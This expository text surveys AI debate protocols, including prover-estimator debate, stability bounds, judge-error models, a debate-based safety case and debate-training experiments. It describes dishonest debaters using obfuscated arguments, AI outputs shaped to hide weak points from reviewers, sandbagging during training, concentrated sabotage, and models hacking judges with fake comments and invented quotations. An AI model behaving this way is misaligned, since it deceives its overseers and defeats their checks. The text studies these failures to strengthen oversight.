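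Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect the same of human reviewers of AI-generated research. Training that rewards approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so those that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This requires no dishonest intent. An AI that had learned from the engineer's past approvals might come to present bridge plans in ways that hide their weak points, because plans presented that way were approved.

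There is some evidence that this kind of optimization carries over from simulated audiences to real ones. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers trained a model to write product descriptions that appealed to a simulated audience. Real people then preferred its descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

But 56% is not much better than half, and the choice of a product description is easier to influence than a decision about a bridge. An opponent also has the same trouble as the AI in predicting the engineer. If simulated people can't predict which comments will convince real ones, a search on a simulation will mostly find arguments that work on the simulation. There may also be no argument that would change the mind of an engineer who has several independent reasons to believe in the cracks and has seen some of them in person.

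But the opponent has an easier job, because only one of its suggestions has to work, while the AI's simulation has to be right about every argument. If each suggestion has an independent 10% chance of working on a real engineer, an opponent that can try 20 of them on similar engineers has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works.

Feedback makes the search even easier. An opponent who sees the engineer's confidence fall from 95% to 85% learns which kind of objection to develop further, whereas a thief who guesses a password wrong usually doesn't learn how close the guess was. The city could keep the engineer's confidence private, limit how many objections one person may submit, or have another AI answer each one. The first two measures would make a blind search much slower, but they wouldn't stop someone who already knew about the reference block.

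## Guarantees from debate protocols and the assumptions they need

A city can't test an engineer's approval against every possible objection, but it can have one AI choose which objections to raise and another answer them. Researchers can prove that, under certain assumptions, the AI arguing for the truth will win this debate whatever its opponent does, which testing a sample of objections could never establish. The proof depends on assumptions about how powerful the debaters are, how the argument is built and how reliable the judge is.

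### Replacing a search with a game

"AI safety via debate" (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) includes a theorem about what a judge can decide in polynomial time, meaning that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one AI offers a proof and the judge checks it, the judge can decide the problems in NP, where every "yes" has a short proof. If two AIs debate and both play optimally, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

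*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches why this works. Suppose Alice claims that a program outputs "yes" after about a trillion steps, far too many for the judge to repeat. She states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point. If her claim is false, at least one of the computation's two halves must contain a mistake, and Bob says which. Alice then states the memory's contents halfway through that half, and so on. After 40 rounds a single step is left, which the judge can check. If Alice's claim is true, she can state the true contents every time, and Bob never has a mistake to point to.

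The judge hears only one path through the argument, but an honest Alice has a good answer to every move Bob could make, so any other path would have led to the same result. This resembles recoverability at every level, with a reply to each objection, a reply to each objection to that reply, and so on. It requires Alice to find the replies and the judge to get the last step right.

### How much the judge has to read

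Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculate how little of the debate the judge needs to read. In a method called cross-examination, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads only that step's number, its two inputs and the result Alice gave. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits for the step's number and three for the values.

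A judge can provably decide any problem that debate can efficiently decide by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. A question a million bits long would need an estimated 20 or so. The exact number depends on how much work the judge's full check would involve. If that work grew with the square of the question's length, cross-examination would still need only about 43 bits.

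The number of bits a person must read is a poor guide to the hours they would spend, because an engineer may need a day to decide whether one step in an argument about steel is sound. These results also assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It is still an open question whether debates between real language models need so little reading.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that a team at OpenAI tried out in 2019. The debaters knew the answers to tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

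At first, debaters defending a wrong answer could often dodge questions and steer the discussion away from their weakest points. The team then made each round focus on a single disputed claim, but dishonest debaters used vague wording and then claimed to have meant whatever suited them. Cross-examination helped by letting the honest debater question several copies of the opponent that couldn't communicate with each other, and show the judge any contradictions. With human debaters, the team had to approximate the copies. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from the complexity class PSPACE to the larger class NEXP.

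The next problem was the obfuscated argument, an argument so large that neither debater can find the small mistake in it. Under the team's rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw, so a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument even if both sides knew it contained a mistake.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from number theory. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. So Bob has to guess which range to challenge, and Alice then divides that range into smaller ones. If each round has ten ranges and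 only one contains a factor, Bob has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right six times in a row.

Something similar could happen with the bridge. The AI might submit a thousand pages of structural analysis. An opposing AI might be sure the conclusion is wrong, based on how the bridge vibrates, but be unable to find the page with the error. The engineer's approval would then survive the debate because nobody could produce the objection that should overturn it.

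An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob then needs only enough computing power to check it. But the full argument may be impractically long. An AI that learned to recognize dangerous cracks from millions of photographs may be right about a crack but unable to write out the reasons.

### Prover-estimator debate

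Prover-estimator debate lets Alice narrow the argument down again, but gives Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the mistake, only to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. In the version of July 2026, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into subclaims whose answers determine the main answer by a rule that everyone has accepted.
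3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A program draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and applies the rule. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
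6. When the claims are simple enough, a person judges the last one, and this judgment replaces the random draw.

The game is zero-sum. The stakes rise with each round, so Alice can make up for earlier losses if she eventually catches Bob in an error. She also receives a small reward at the start if an answer drawn at random according to Bob's first probability matches hers.

Suppose Bob says there is a 40% chance that the bridge has dangerous cracks, and Alice says this is too low. If Bob's probabilities for her subclaims imply a 90% chance of cracks, Alice can expect to win half of that round's stake. Bob can therefore expect to lose if he accepts her reasons but rejects her conclusion. If he rejects her reasons too, Alice can pursue one of them until it reaches a person who can check it.

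Now suppose Alice's main claim is false and she breaks it into ten subclaims that must all be true for the main claim to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that the main claim is certainly false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is 90% likely to be true. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in that round. She could gain in a later round only if she knew which subclaim was false. Bob no longer loses for failing to find the flaw, as he did in the older protocol, and Alice loses if she can't find an error in his probabilities.

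Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees, which depend on the number of rounds d and a number ρ that measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. An honest Alice with a suitable argument can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. And for any Alice, some Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her average earnings to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

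where η is an error term that a more powerful Bob can make smaller. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 0.0039. An Alice who gives the wrong answer to a tenth of the questions earns at most 0.0035 plus η. Honesty pays better as long as η is small, but the difference is slight, so training might need many debates to detect it.

The limit on a dishonest Alice holds only on average over the questions, so she might still win a debate about a particular bridge. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but not that training will find him. The bound on his computing power grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims Alice uses, so it is moderate only if she uses few. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

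### Fragile and robust arguments

The definition of ρ starts from the correct answers z to the subclaims and the rule M that turns them into a main answer. Let z′ be answers drawn from any probability distribution that gets each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρ·ε.

(This ρ is unrelated to the bound on damage in the definition of a low-stakes setting.)

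Suppose the case for replacing the bridge is a nine-step calculation, and every step has to be right. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that all nine are equally likely to be the wrong one. If the whole calculation is correct, his probability is off by only 1/9 on each step but by 1 on the conclusion, so ρ is 9.

Now suppose the case consists of nine sound inspections that all found cracks, and the majority decides. Five of them would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion. To reject it with certainty, Bob has to put the chance that each inspection is wrong at 5/9, so ρ is 9/5, or 1.8. If fewer inspections found cracks, the argument is more fragile:

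| Argument | What would reverse it | ρ | Largest error about the conclusion if Bob is off by 5 points on each subclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine steps, all needed | 1 wrong step out of 9 | 9 | 45 points |
| Majority of nine inspections, 5 found cracks | 1 wrong out of those 5 | 5 | 25 points |
| Majority of nine inspections, 6 found cracks | 2 wrong out of those 6 | 3 | 15 points |
| Majority of nine inspections, 9 found cracks | 5 wrong out of 9 | 1.8 | 9 points |

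An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one answer given others. This made the main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found the mistake and replaced the definition with the one above, which limits only the error on each subclaim taken alone.

The difference matters when subclaims can fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the technicians calibrated the instruments for all nine inspections against the same faulty reference block. Each inspection then has only a 5% chance of being wrong, but if eight are wrong, the ninth is too. A 5% limit on conditional probabilities would exclude this case. The corrected definition includes it and still guarantees that the majority is wrong at most 9% of the time.

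True claims need a ρ-stable argument to be sure of winning, but false claims lose on average even if the argument for them is fragile. For example, a nine-step calculation might be correct or obfuscated. In both cases, Bob can say that one step is wrong but he doesn't know which. If the calculation is correct, Alice can challenge his probability for a single step, but it is off by only 1/9, or by 1/81 for each substep if she splits the step into nine. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both. An AI could therefore count a win as evidence for a claim, but a loss might only mean the argument was fragile.

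Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. That seems right for deciding whether to trust an AI's research. It is less reassuring for the bridge, because failing to establish that there are cracks could leave traffic on it when it is dangerous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that fragile arguments will mostly be mathematical, in which case a computer could check the proofs and debate could handle messier evidence.

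A ρ-stable argument can still lead to a verdict that doesn't survive. The definition takes the correct answers to the subclaims as fixed and limits the effect of small errors about them. If the engineer learns that the reference block was faulty, all nine answers may change at once, which stability doesn't protect against. The engineer might also withdraw approval after losing faith in a single inspector, even though the rule requires five failures. However, someone who has checked a fragile nine-step calculation by computer may never give it up. In formal argumentation, stability instead means that no permitted new argument changes what the rules accept.

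### A guarantee for every question

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, removed the averaging over questions. In their protocol, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates ρ from her answers, and Alice loses immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities chosen to make a false one hard to hide, and the debate continues from there until a person judges the last subclaim.

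Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical method, and everyone has agreed to go by the majority. If most of the papers don't support it, at least 17 of her 66 answers must be false, so Bob has about a 26% chance of picking a false one at random, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers, one false answer could change the result. Bob might have to check all 50, so with a limit of, say, ρ = 4, he can reject the argument as too fragile.

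If Alice's main answer is false, she loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this minimum is 1 in 64. About 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching her at least once, whereas checking every subclaim of 99 papers over three rounds would take 970,299 human judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it learns about human judgment only by asking questions.

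This worst-case guarantee covers every question and every strategy Alice could use. Each debater also does best by being honest, whatever the other does. But the proof assumes that the person who judges the last subclaim is always right.

Suppose the judge makes random mistakes 2% of the time. An honest Alice would lose about four of the 190 debates, and a dishonest one might lose only about seven, so a single loss would no longer prove that she had lied. More debates could separate the two rates if the mistakes were random, but not if some kind of claim reliably fooled the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives guarantees for a person questioning a single AI, but they require limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Whoever uses the method has to supply both limits.

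### Judges who are wrong in unknown places

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to allow for systematic mistakes by the judge. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution, but that nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob may choose a set of questions making up at most ε of the distribution. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the judge's answer with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would succeed no matter which such set of answers is wrong.

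A list of the questions Bob distrusts would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob at the start. The copy flags the questions to distrust as they come up, and the developers test it on a random sample to check that it doesn't flag too many.

It is hard to decide which distribution of questions ε should refer to. Suppose engineers correctly answer 99% of the questions in their ordinary work. Debaters rewarded for winning may learn to steer almost every debate toward the other 1%, so an engineer judging those debates could be wrong most of the time. The developers could instead measure ε on the questions that trained debaters put to the judge, which they can observe. But they would still have to assume that people are usually right about questions that a debater may have chosen because people get them wrong.

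Using the distribution of ordinary questions can also make Bob too powerful. Questions about one bridge are a tiny share of all engineering questions, so Bob might be allowed to overrule every answer about it, and Alice could then never prove that the bridge has cracks.

It is also unclear how to choose ε without an answer key. Irving suggested that larger teams with more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the protocol stopped making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. That would protect against as many mistakes as the task allows, but it wouldn't show that the judge makes no more mistakes than that.

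The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a more general worry, that debates could present people with questions unlike any they have considered, either by accident or because a debater had found something that works on people like a jailbreak. Dai thinks people deal with unfamiliar questions through philosophical reasoning, which is slow and depends on the path it takes. People who accept a bad philosophical argument can be very hard to talk out of it, so even an excellent reply from the honest debater might not correct the verdict.

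Irving broadly agreed. He hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from the questions people usually get right. He also suggested formalizing parts of a subject so that fewer questions depend on human judgment. Dai doubted that formalizing would work in philosophy, where formal theories have often looked right at first but later turned out to be flawed.

Irving compared such theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works well over a wide range. Dai replied that we can't formally say where our philosophical theories are right, and that relying on them could be disastrous if adversaries were looking for where the theories fail. Irving answered that people often have a rough idea of where a theory has been tested, so a debater could argue that a question lies outside that range, even if the judge could never understand the better theory needed to answer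 it. The AI would then leave some questions unanswered. Irving accepted that this would limit what people could use the AI for, but thought the limit might be acceptable unless, for example, an adversary gained a decisive advantage by using the better theory.

### An error rate in place of the worst case

Buhl and colleagues show how a developer might use debate without worst-case assurance. Their safety case for an AI research agent needs four main claims. The first is that training has made the agent good at the debate game. The second is that an agent that is good at the game gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases. The third is that this error rate stays below some ε while the agent is in use, and the fourth is that errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

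The developer continues debate training while the agent works to keep the error rate down, and limits the harm by having the agent do its research in a data center with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours, the agent returns something like a research paper, and the developer resets the data center. A version of the model trained to find faults then debates the paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time.

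Buhl and colleagues assume that any remaining errors could be part of a coordinated plan to do as much damage as possible. They still have to consider the worst case, but only for a limited number of bad actions instead of every argument a judge might hear.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, ε is 1%, and successful sabotage requires 50 bad actions. The average run then contains at most ten bad actions. But a fifth of the runs could contain 50 each if the others contained none, so a limit on the average is weak protection against an agent that concentrates its errors. Buhl and colleagues therefore want a calculation of how likely a single run is to contain enough bad actions for sabotage. They also require that separate runs can't coordinate, since a harmful plan could otherwise build up over several of them.

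They don't think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind. For example, an agent might deliberately avoid good strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. They also left the evidence for stability blank. They wrote their sketch in 2025, before the correction to prover-estimator debate, but the corrected theorem wouldn't supply this evidence because it assumes stability.

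The safety case also excludes questions that require value judgments, so it wouldn't cover the choice between the village bridge and the highway. For high-stakes decisions, Buhl and colleagues suggest holding debates about possible actions before the agent takes any of them. They also think people may make fewer errors where errors would do the most harm, but they are far from confident in either idea.

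### Training by debate

Developers can at least test whether training produces good debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. When the model only submitted solutions, it learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began adding fake comments attributed to the judge or an opponent, and by 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained them.

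The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, arguing that each solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed much closer to the truth, and accuracy remained near its peak instead of falling. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% versus 72.6% without a critic. Training with the correct answers as the reward reached 77.3%. For problems without an answer key, avoiding the later decline may matter more than the two extra points, because nobody would know when to stop training.

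But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the experiment, but this also made subtle errors harder to explain. They think training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and letting the first model reply made the judge more accurate.

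In a similar experiment the same year, Wells and colleagues found that debate training improved accuracy, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that that experiment used easier problems, which the model could mostly solve from the start. Until someone compares the two setups directly, it is hard to say which result other developers should expect.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a possible test to run before training. A critic improved the judge's accuracy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this, and the judge checked the answer less often after seeing the critic's response. With only five pairings, other differences between the models might explain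 the result.

None of these experiments used human judges, or broke claims down over many rounds as the protocols with proven guarantees do. Kenton and colleagues also found it hard to train a critic to persuade a judge of the truth. A critic trained on the correct answers learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict instead, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change. An honest debater might also struggle to persuade an engineer who had already made up their mind, even if it knew which reply should restore the correct verdict.
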